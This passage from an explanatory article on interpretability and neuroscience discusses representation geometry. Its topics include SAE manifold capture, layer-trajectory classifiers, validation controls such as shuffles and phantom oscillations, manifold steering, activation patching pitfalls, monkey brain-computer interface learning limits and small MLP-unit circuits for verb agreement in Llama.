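On its way from 300 to 700, the activity therefore left the curve of means, passed through a region associated with a wide spread, and then approached the new state. A wide spread is reasonable when the evidence conflicts. For example, an equal mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224.

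The researchers compared the model with an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one unchanging normal distribution. After n numbers from the new distribution, this observer's predictions have approximately

mean = (300 × 1000 + 700n) / (1000 + n)

and

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² × 1000n / (1000 + n)²).

| Numbers since the switch | Observer's mean | Observer's standard deviation |
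|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 224 |

Llama adjusted much faster than this, which rules out a simple running average of all the numbers. The comparison doesn't show that Llama's predictions were better or worse than they should have been, because an observer that expected occasional changes would also adjust quickly.

In another test, the distribution switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers. The model responded faster to later switches, and its activity moved more directly between the two states. This is early evidence that it had picked up the pattern of switching as well as the two distributions. All these experiments used lists of numbers, where the correct mean and spread are known. Such quantities are harder to define in ordinary text.

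### How sparse features represent a curve

The ten counting features in Claude covered their curve neatly, but SAE features don't always cover a curve this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three possibilities. In *capture*, the same small group of features is active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths give the position along it. In *shattering*, each part of the curve has its own features. In *dilution*, many features cover overlapping parts, and no small group describes the whole curve.

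Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle,

(cos θ, sin θ, 1).

An SAE could shatter the circle with seven features, each pointing to one day. Only one feature would be active at a time, with an activation of √2, or 1.41. It could instead capture the circle with three features pointing towards

(2 cos φ, 2 sin φ, 1), where φ is 0°, 120° or 240°.

Their activations would be √5(1 + cos(θ − φ))/3. All three would be active on every day, and their activations would always add up to √5, or about 2.24.

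Both sets reconstruct the seven days exactly. The three-feature set uses fewer features and preserves the circular order more clearly, but an SAE with a penalty on total activation favours the seven separate features because their total is lower (1.41 versus 2.24).

Bhalla and colleagues tested the three possibilities on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They used TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. They shattered the shapes when fewer could be active and diluted them when many more could.

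The researchers found dilution in a real model. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructions of curves representing concepts such as dates, colours and temperature kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions containing the curve. Among the features for years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a temperature example in which one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows the continuous scale between cold and heat.

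#### Putting the pieces back together

Features that cover the same curve need not point in similar directions, so comparing their directions may not reveal that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features were active at the same time. They recorded each feature as sᵢ = +1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted an *Ising model*,

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

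where the first sum covers each pair of features once. The value hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other features. Capture should produce positive values. Shattering should produce strongly negative ones, because only one part of the curve is active at a time.

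The researchers tested five ways to group nine features from the curves for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the three groups most clearly, and comparing the features' directions failed. When they applied the Ising model to a whole SAE, it recovered some known curves and found an unexpected one related to measurement error in scientific text. But the comparison was small, and the researchers consider this kind of grouping an unreliable workaround. Features that respond to several things make the groups harder to separate.

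SAE features can change between training runs, and one reason may be that different runs divide the same curve in different ways. But Gurnee and colleagues found similar counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, perhaps because the start of each line gives the curve a fixed beginning.

### Measuring a path through the layers

Several studies in 2026 measured the path that activity takes from the first layer to the last. The simplest measure is the total length,

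L = Σ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖.

Another is the average angle between one step and the next. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) combines this angle with the ratio of the path's length to the straight-line distance between its ends. The two measures can disagree:

| Path | Average turn | Length | Distance between ends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1) | 90° | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
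| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) | 90° | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both paths turn equally sharply, but the second nearly returns to where it began. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses the inverse of this ratio, among other measures, to estimate how uncertain a model is.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, suggest that sharper turns reflect more complex computation. They compared 150 short prompts in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They reported an average turn of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41° to 48°) for multi-step reasoning and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15° to 18°) for small changes in wording. This difference nearly disappeared in networks with random weights.

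That control suggests that the difference depends on training, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes the turns, because the two sets of prompts also contained different words. Another control shuffled the order of the layers, but this would make almost any smooth path jagged. The caption for the paper's results on ambiguous words also describes one of its figures as coming from "mock data". The measurements need to be repeated independently before anyone relies on them.

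#### Classifying whole paths

Damirchi and colleagues tested whether measures like these could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They ran questions with candidate answers through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and measured the speed, acceleration, curvature and length of the paths. Some measures worked well on some datasets, but none was consistently reliable.

They then trained a small recurrent network to read the complete path. Its input was the change in the residual stream at each layer,

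dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ,

for one token after another. Subtracting one layer from the next removes content that stays constant, such as some information about the words themselves. The researchers trained this classifier on one dataset at a time and tested it on eight others. They compared it with a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training dataset | Probe's average accuracy on other datasets | Path classifier's average accuracy on other datasets |
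|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50.6% | 53.0% |

The path classifier had the higher average for all eight training datasets, by 5.7 percentage points overall. It did not win every individual comparison. It is also a much more flexible model than a linear probe and receives far more information, so the researchers tested which parts of that information mattered:

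| Classifier trained on ARC-Challenge | Average accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5% |
| Recurrent network, middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% |
| Recurrent network, all layers, final token | 73.7% |
| All layers and tokens, with their order ignored | 73.2% |
| All layers and tokens, in order | 79.3% |

A recurrent network did no better than the probe when it had only the middle layer, so its advantage came from the other layers. The order of the changes also helped. When the researchers trained on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, the final token alone did almost as well as the full path (76.1% against 76.3%). A simple probe with access to every layer would be a useful comparison.

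The case for using changes instead of the activations themselves is weaker. After training on ARC-Challenge, the same recurrent network reached 83.6% on other datasets with the original activations and 79.3% with changes. But after training on OpenBookQA, it reached 69.9% with the original activations and 76.8% with changes. In a separate test on toxic language, the researchers trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another with less obvious wording. Changes did better than the original activations in three of four models, but by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

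## Checking that the structure is real and used

Testing a classifier on other datasets, as Damirchi and colleagues did, guards against overfitting, but a pattern in population activity can mislead in other ways. It may come from the inputs or from the analysis, and even a genuine pattern may have no effect on what the network does. A sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks:

| Check | Error it catches |
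|---|---|
| Fit on one part of the data and test on another | A pattern that fits accidents of the sample |
| Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels or trials | A score that the method would reach without any real relationship |
| Repeat it on an untrained network | Structure that comes from the inputs or the architecture |
| Change the random seed and the fitting method | Structure that depends on how the researcher fitted it |
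| Change the activity and watch the output | Structure that the network doesn't use |

### Held-out data and shuffles

Held-out data are useful even without labels. Each extra principal component explains more of the variance in the data used to find it, so you can't use those data to decide how many components to keep. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used held-out data to choose the number of dimensions for a factor analysis of recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys. Factor analysis separates patterns shared between signals from each signal's own noise. The researchers fitted models with 2 to 30 dimensions to three-quarters of a day's data, then calculated how probable each model made the remaining quarter. The best number of dimensions averaged 9.8 over 88 days, but ranged from 4 to 16.

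The researcher must also make every choice without looking at the test data. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of a network's 32 layers on 100 examples, and none of the layers contains any information about the label. Each probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 32 will score about 60%. Anyone who picks the layer with the best score needs a third set of examples to measure its accuracy.

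Shuffling the labels shows what score the whole procedure reaches when there is nothing to find. The researcher repeats every step, including the choice of layer, on many shuffled copies of the data. If b of B shuffled copies score at least as well as the real data, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

The shuffle has to preserve any dependence between examples. Suppose the data contain 100 sentences from each of ten documents, every sentence has its document's label, and each document has sentences in both the training and test sets. A probe that recognises the documents will do well even if the labels are meaningless. Shuffling the labels of whole documents would show this, because the probe would do equally well with the shuffled labels, whereas shuffling the labels of individual sentences would bring the score down to chance and make the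 real result look impressive.

Shuffling trials, as Kafashan and colleagues did, instead shows whether a result depends on the neurons varying together.

None of these tests makes up for a small recording. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) applied a permutation test to data from motor cortex and advised caution about results based on few neurons or few experimental conditions.

### Waves from random data

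PCA can produce smooth waves from data that contain no rhythm. Maxwell Shinn demonstrated this and called the waves "phantom oscillations", as Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. The waves appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the same signal occurs with different delays.

The reason is easiest to see with smoothed noise. Suppose each of many units produces independent random numbers for one second, and a researcher smooths them with a Gaussian kernel of width w. To avoid complications at the edges, treat the end of the second as joined to its beginning. The time course of each principal component is then an eigenvector of the matrix of covariances between moments. After smoothing, the covariance between two moments depends only on the time m between them, so we can write it as c(m). Applying this matrix to a cosine wave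 gives

Σ c(m) cos(ω(t − m)) = [Σ c(m) cos(ωm)] cos(ωt),

because c(m) is the same for positive and negative m and the sine terms cancel. The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same holds for a sine wave. The variance of each wave is proportional to

exp(−ω²w²),

so smoothing leaves most of the variance in the slowest waves. The sine and cosine of each frequency form a pair of components with equal variance:

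| Kernel width | One cycle per second | Two cycles per second | Three cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 39% | 29% | 18% |
| 100 ms | 74% | 23% | 3% |

With a 100-millisecond kernel, two components contain about three-quarters of the variance, and they trace a circle when plotted against each other. A researcher could easily mistake this circle for a rotation in the population's activity, even though every unit was producing independent noise.

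Shifts in time have the same effect. In a short simulation, Konstantin (2012) generated 50 random values, repeated each one five times to make a vector of 250 numbers, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The shifts wrap around the end of the vector, so the covariance between two positions again depends only on the distance between them. The principal components must therefore be close to sine and cosine waves, whatever the original random values were.

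A path through layers can also look orderly when it is random. If each layer added an independent random vector to the residual stream, the state would take a random walk. For a long walk in many dimensions, the first principal component follows half a cycle of a cosine wave across layers and contains 61% of the variance. The second follows a full cycle and contains 15%. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

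According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), the warning signs of phantom oscillations are that each component usually has a different frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper argues that the structure in its own network, which learned to predict the properties of atomic nuclei, isn't a phantom of this kind. The leading components of the network's representation of proton number separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain that split, because it makes the representations of neighbouring numbers more alike.

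A stronger check is to run the same analysis on random data with the same smoothness. Testing on held-out trials can expose a circle produced by noise that differs between trials, because weights that give a circle in half of the trials won't give one in the other half. But if each neuron has a smooth response of arbitrary shape that repeats on every trial, the circle will appear in both halves.

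PCA uses only variances and covariances, so very different data can produce the same components. Dyer and Kording show that a single cloud of points, several separate clouds and a line in the shape of a dinosaur can all have identical principal components. They also note that a method designed to detect rotations can find them where none exist, which is part of the dispute about motor cortex.

### Untrained networks

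A network with random weights can contain a lot of structure. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and the first layer multiplies them by a random matrix. Before any nonlinearity, the layer's activity is cos θ times one random vector plus sin θ times another. In a large layer, these two vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the activity forms an almost perfect circle before any training.

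Probes can succeed for a similar reason. An untrained language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a different random vector, so a probe with enough weights can separate almost any two groups of tokens. It may also be accurate on new examples that contain the same tokens.

Training can't have produced a result that is just as strong in an untrained network, which is why the controls with random weights in earlier studies were valuable. They showed that the difference in path curvature that Pandey and colleagues found depended on training, but that sparse features can receive plausible descriptions without training. A trained network might still use structure that training didn't produce, because it can learn to use information that is already in a convenient form in its inputs.

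### Seeds, optimisers and a reproduction

Several sets of probe weights may fit the same data equally well. If the activities a₁ and a₂ of two units both equal s, the readout w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ recovers s exactly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) are all correct, although they point in different directions. The starting weights, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and any penalty on the weights' size determine which solution the fit reaches. A claim about a probe's direction therefore needs more support than a claim about its accuracy.

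An independent reproduction of Sarfati and colleagues' study of belief curves shows how a structure can be real without the model using it. The researcher repeated the experiments on the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, and again found two curves at roughly right angles, one for the estimated mean and one for the estimated spread. The reproduction also matched the original study on the probes' accuracy, the path after a sudden change in the numbers, and the finding that the two curves do not combine by addition.

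The researcher could not reproduce one set of published values. Sarfati and colleagues had tested whether they could estimate the probe direction for one mean by interpolating between the probes for other means, and measured success by the cosine between the estimated and actual directions. The cosines in the reproduction were substantially lower. The researcher tried different types of probe, two layers, one or five random seeds, and all four interpolation methods in the paper, but no combination reached the published values. The authors' released code didn't reach them either, even though its probes had almost exactly the published accuracy. The researcher's best guess was that the public code lacked some step in the original analysis.

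Sarfati and colleagues' result about the last layer depended on the optimiser. They trained their probes with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and found an abrupt change at that layer in the number of dimensions that the probe directions occupied. When the reproduction used L-BFGS, which finds the minimum more precisely, the change disappeared and the directions occupied few dimensions at every layer. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought part of the effect back. At least some of the effect therefore came from how the probes were fitted, and readers could not have known this from the AdamW results alone.

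The shape of the activity was more robust than the shape of the probes, which makes sense because the activity curves were averages of recorded activations and involved much less fitting. But the reproduction used the same model and the same kind of number lists, so it tested the analysis more than it tested whether the finding generalises.

### Large signals and important signals

PCA treats a direction as important if activity varies a lot along it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe experiments where this assumption fails badly, even though the structure in the activity is real and the network uses all of it.

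The researchers trained a small network to report two independent features of each list of binary inputs. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and used both in the same way in its last hidden layer, as input to a simple linear classification. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature only about 5%.

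The leading principal components separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one. Looking at single units would not have helped much, because most responded to the easy feature, and even those with information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

This bias also affects comparisons between networks. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures how different a network's activity is for each pair of inputs, then correlates these differences with those from another network. Take four inputs covering every combination of two features, each equal to +1 or −1. Compare a network that represents both features with two networks that represent one each, using squared distances:

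| Variance of the features in the first network | Correlation with the easy-only network | Correlation with the hard-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten times larger for the easy feature | 0.996 | −0.42 |

The first network computes both features exactly in both rows, but in the second row RSA makes it look almost identical to a network that doesn't represent the hard feature at all.

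Lampinen and colleagues found that a network that had learned both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. They also found that networks trained on the same set of hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

The researchers traced the bias to two main causes. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, a network can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, through different intermediate steps. These steps discard different information, so no transformation fully converts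 one version into another. When a network spreads the computation over several versions, less of the variance follows the feature. The researchers recovered part of the missing variance when they allowed for the different versions in their regressions.

The bias also favoured features that were more common in the training data, and it appeared in transformers and image networks as well as in the small networks. Researchers don't know whether brains have the same bias. If they do, the *noise ceiling* often used in neuroscience could be misleading. Researchers measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and treat the result as the best that any model could do. But two people might compute the same thing with incompatible patterns of activity. Researchers would then treat those patterns as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling while missing part of the computation.

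Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An observer without the key would see no meaningful pattern in the numbers, even though the calculation depends on every one of them.

A component's size therefore doesn't show how much it matters to the network's output. In the earlier two-unit example, suppose the rest of the network uses only the sum, a₁ + a₂. The sentence's tone then has no effect on the output, although it accounts for most of the variance and a probe can recover it perfectly.

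### Information the network doesn't use

Hu and colleagues give examples from both fields of information that researchers can decode but that may not affect behaviour. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy in decoding a property is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

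To test for use, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the output changes as expected. If v is a direction of length 1, then

a′ = a + (t − vᵀa)v

sets the readout along v to a target value t and leaves all the perpendicular directions alone. Setting t to the readout's average over many inputs removes the information. Taking t from another input, a method known as *activation patching*, replaces it. Adding a fixed amount along v is called *steering*.

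In the two-unit example, the probes for tone and for the subject's number are both perfectly accurate, but intervening on the two features has different effects. Moving the activity along (1, −1) changes tone but not the sum that the network uses, so the output stays the same. Moving it along (1, 1) changes both the subject's number and the output.

### Steering along a curve

If activity lies on a curve, a straight line between two points on it may pass through states that the network does not normally reach. For example, if the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. The shorter path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

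*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. The researchers used PCA to reduce the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each possible answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities to describe its normal behaviour.

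Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes an experiment that replaced the model's activations with 50 points along each path and recorded the model's answers. On the curved path from one day to another, probability moved steadily through the days in between. On the straight path, it often jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and some of the most likely outputs were not days at all.

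To measure how unusual each output was, the researchers calculated its distance from the nearest point q on the curve of normal outputs,

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of answer i. This is zero when the two distributions are identical. They accumulated the distance along each path.

They also ran the test in reverse. Starting from a series of normal outputs, they searched for activations that would produce them, without telling the search to follow the curve of activations. The last two columns below give the R² between the curved path and either the straight path or the path that the search found:

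| Task | Deviation on straight path | Deviation on curved path | R² of straight path | R² of path from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The curved path kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal on average. Some of this advantage follows from the method, since a curve drawn through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday should make the model answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activations have a fairly direct effect on the output. The reverse test is better evidence that the curve matters, because the path in that test came from the outputs. But the match was much weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

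The method also worked on surfaces. The researchers gave the model long sequences of words produced by random moves on a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned which words were neighbours. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions along that dimension of the grid and barely changed their position in the other. In a separate network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill, while straight steering produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars before a sudden jump to the endpoint.

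The straight path also changes more than it should in Llama's estimates of a list of numbers. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activity in a straight line from the average for one mean to the average for another, the spread of the model's predictions increased as their mean changed. Moving the activity along the curve changed the mean but left the spread largely unaffected, at least within a certain range. The independent reproduction had the same result, and gradually turning the probe direction to follow the curve worked better there than pushing along one fixed direction.

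A probe for the mean can therefore be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor direction for steering, because it only has to separate activations that occur naturally. Steering along that direction can also move the activity off the curve and into states that affect the spread.

### Opening a dormant pathway

Intervening on a direction can change the network's output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. This happens when the direction combines a component that carries information but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but is normally never active.

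Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 equals s, the number of the sentence's subject, but nothing later in the network reads it. Unit 2 is always zero, but would affect the output if it ever changed. The network really gets s through another route, r, that bypasses the layer:

y = r + 2a₂, with r = s.

A researcher now tests the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Its readout is s/√2, so it decodes the subject's number perfectly. The researcher takes a plural sentence, where s = −1, and patches in the readout from a singular one:

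| Intervention on the plural sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch the readout along v | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Patch unit 1 only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch the whole layer | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Patching along v reverses the output, as the researcher hoped. But to increase the readout, the patch had to split the change between the two units. This pushed unit 2 to 1, a value it never otherwise takes, and activated a dormant pathway. The direction passed both the decoding and intervention tests, even though the network doesn't normally use this layer to tell singular from plural.

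The risk grows when a researcher searches many directions for the one with the largest effect on the output, because a large layer may have many directions that could affect the rest of the network but are rarely active on natural inputs. Based on the table, one check is to patch the whole layer from the same source. If patching a small part of the layer has an effect and patching the whole layer has none, the smaller patch has probably moved the network into an unnatural state. It also helps to split the direction into pieces, test each one, and compare every patched activation with the values that occur on ordinary inputs.

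The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component is unused because removing it has little effect. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable attention heads in a language model, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary between inputs. Brains also compensate for disruptions. When researchers temporarily silenced one side of a motor region in mice preparing a movement, activity there recovered quickly after the silencing stopped, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Each side could apparently restore the other, so silencing only one would have made the region look less important than it is.

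Sudden disruption can also exaggerate a component's role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The brief silencing seems to disturb other circuits that normally receive the region's signals. Finding that a component affects the output is therefore only a first step towards knowing what it does. A researcher with a specific account of its role can predict which intermediate signals should change and which should stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, used the counting heads in Claude to predict an unusual mistake.

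### Asking monkeys for unusual activity

Researchers can't set a brain's activity as precisely as a network's activations, but they can run another kind of test with a *brain–computer interface* (BCI), which turns recorded activity into the movement of a cursor. Because they choose the rule that turns activity into movement, they can require patterns that the animal doesn't normally produce and see whether it can learn them.

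Sadtler and colleagues did this with the two monkeys whose recordings they had analysed with factor analysis. The monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets using signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. At the start of each day, the researchers found ten dimensions that captured the main ways in which the signals varied together. They called this space the *intrinsic manifold*. The BCI converted the signals, u, into positions on the ten dimensions with a matrix F, and then into a change in the cursor's velocity with another matrix D:

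D F u.

Once a monkey was using this rule well, the researchers secretly changed it by inserting a matrix P that reordered its inputs:

within the manifold: D P F u; outside the manifold: D F P u.

When the BCI switched to a new mapping within the manifold, the monkey could still control the cursor with its usual patterns, but each pattern moved the cursor differently. When the new mapping was outside the manifold, the ten patterns that the BCI responded to no longer matched how the signals normally varied together.

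For example, suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, and the cursor's speed is the sum of their activities, a₁ + a₂. If the rule changes to −(a₁ + a₂), the animal only has to reverse what it did before, but if it changes to a₁ − a₂, the cursor won't move until the animal can activate one neuron without the other.

The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to learn each new rule. They generally regained good control of the cursor in 42 sessions with a change inside the manifold, but their performance mostly stayed poor in 54 sessions with a change outside it. When the original rule returned after a change inside the manifold, the monkeys were briefly worse at it, a sign that they had learned the new rule. This did not happen after changes outside the manifold, though the difference in after-effect between the two kinds of change was statistically clear in only one of the two monkeys.

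The researchers made the two kinds of change equally hard in other respects. Both caused the same initial drop in performance, turned the rule through similar angles in state space and required similar changes in individual neurons' preferred directions. For one monkey, the researchers also matched the number of possible new rules. Later recordings suggest that monkeys learn such changes mainly by reusing existing activity patterns for different movements, rather than creating new ones.

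This is strong evidence that the manifold reflects a real limit on the population, because a by-product of the analysis would not have predicted what the monkeys could learn. The limit is not absolute, since the monkeys did learn some of the rules outside the manifold, perhaps because a simple cursor task had not revealed all the patterns that the neurons could produce. Sadtler and colleagues also suggested that practice over several days might expand or turn the manifold.

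#### Reversing the path

*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (Emily Oby and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether monkeys could change the order of their neural activity. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), a BCI cursor gave rhesus monkeys live feedback about their own neural activity. The researchers asked them to move the cursor in ways that followed the natural sequence of activity, and in ways that required the activity to go sideways or backwards.

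The monkeys could see what they had to do and were rewarded for success, but they could not reverse the sequence. Pecchia quotes Byron Yu, one of the researchers, in *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity* as saying that the sequences are obligatory over one to two hours. Orsborn (2025) likewise concludes in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* that these patterns can't change rapidly, and compares the limit to the plateau people reach when practising a tennis serve.

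The monkeys' failure to reverse the path of neural activity suggests a rule that favours one direction, as in a recurrent network where each state determines the next. Slow changes in the neurons' activity alone can't explain the failure, because a path would then be just as smooth backwards as forwards, and the monkeys should have managed both.

The experiment does not show where that rule comes from. It could come from connections within the motor cortex or from repeated signals from other brain regions or the senses. Yin (2026) studied people who controlled a brain–machine interface and found that the timing of activity was less fixed than a one-way path might suggest. Short and long movements in the same direction began from the same state, but during long ones the activity settled into a nearly steady state until the person reached the goal. Yin attributes the difference to inputs from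 outside the motor cortex that continue throughout the movement.

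## When single units are the better thing to study

Researchers can run the same checks on single units as on directions. Inside the MLP block of a language model, some small sets of units do about as well on these checks as sparse autoencoder features.

### Two hundred units for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They used an existing benchmark with four sentence patterns, three of which include a second noun that could mislead the model:

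| Sentence | Correct verb | Changed sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |

For each pattern, they used 300 pairs like these to find the relevant units and another 40 to test those units. They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

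The researchers were looking for a *circuit*, a small set of components that produces the behaviour by itself. To test a candidate circuit C, they replaced the activation of every component outside it with that component's average over many sentences, then measured m(C). They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and leaving everything else alone, which gives m(C̄). If m(M) is the value for the intact model and m(∅) is the value with every component averaged out, then

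faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

and

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where each m is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged out, 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.2 with only the rest working. The faithfulness is then 0.95 and the completeness 0.05.

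Both measures are needed because networks often have backups. Suppose either of two units is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit containing just one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but averaging out that unit changes nothing, so the circuit's completeness is also 1. Only a circuit with both units scores perfectly on both measures.

Llama has too many units to test every combination, so the researchers gave each unit an attribution score and kept those with the highest scores. Their first method, integrated gradients, multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two sentences of a pair by how much m changes with that activation. This rate of change is averaged over several steps between the two activations. With this method, circuits built from activations inside the MLP block were about one-hundredth the size of circuits built from the block's outputs. Circuits built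 from SAE features were still somewhat smaller than those built from units.

The researchers closed that gap by switching to a method called RelP. It calculates how m changes with each unit after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with fixed multipliers, and it needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. About 200 MLP units, less than 0.05% of Llama's 458,752, then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness in the original model. The number of different units may be lower, because the same unit at two token positions counts as two.

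Internal activations also had an advantage over outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers ranked units without using the changed sentences.

### Why so few units are enough

A privileged basis could explain the difference between the inside of the block and its outputs. Suppose one MLP unit has the activation s, the number of the subject. The block writes this to 100 output components with a weight of 0.1 each, and a later layer reads them back with the same weights. The later layer receives

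100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × s = s,

and each output component supplies 1% of it. A circuit that keeps 90% of the signal needs 90 output components, but only one internal unit.

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the nonlinear function inside the block favours putting s on one internal unit. The outputs have no such function. They did not test this directly, but their attribution scores are consistent with it. A few internal units scored much higher than the rest, and the internal units' scores varied more than the outputs' scores did.

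SAEs trained on the block's outputs also produced small circuits, so the outputs must contain a small set of directions for verb agreement that don't line up with single components. The study therefore shows that MLP units are much better than badly chosen axes and about as good as learned directions, but not that units are better than directions in general.

### Small circuits with mixed units

Even a small circuit can contain units with several meanings. In Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit, one unit in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clear, but seem to fall on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A unit in layer 30 activates positively at the end of English phrases that join two names, and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages.

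The benchmark contains only four patterns of English sentence, so it can't reveal these other meanings. For example, if every test sentence had the tone c = +2, the earlier unit a₁ = s + c would be 3 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. It would then make a perfect circuit by itself, even though it responds mostly to tone in ordinary text.

Units with mixed meanings can still be useful for controlling a model. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method found 257 important units. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance,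 suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

Surprisingly, changing the activation of one unit was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions of this kind. However, the simplified account of the Dallas question leaves out more than 200 of the 257 units, and the researchers acknowledge that a full circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

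### Selective units and important units

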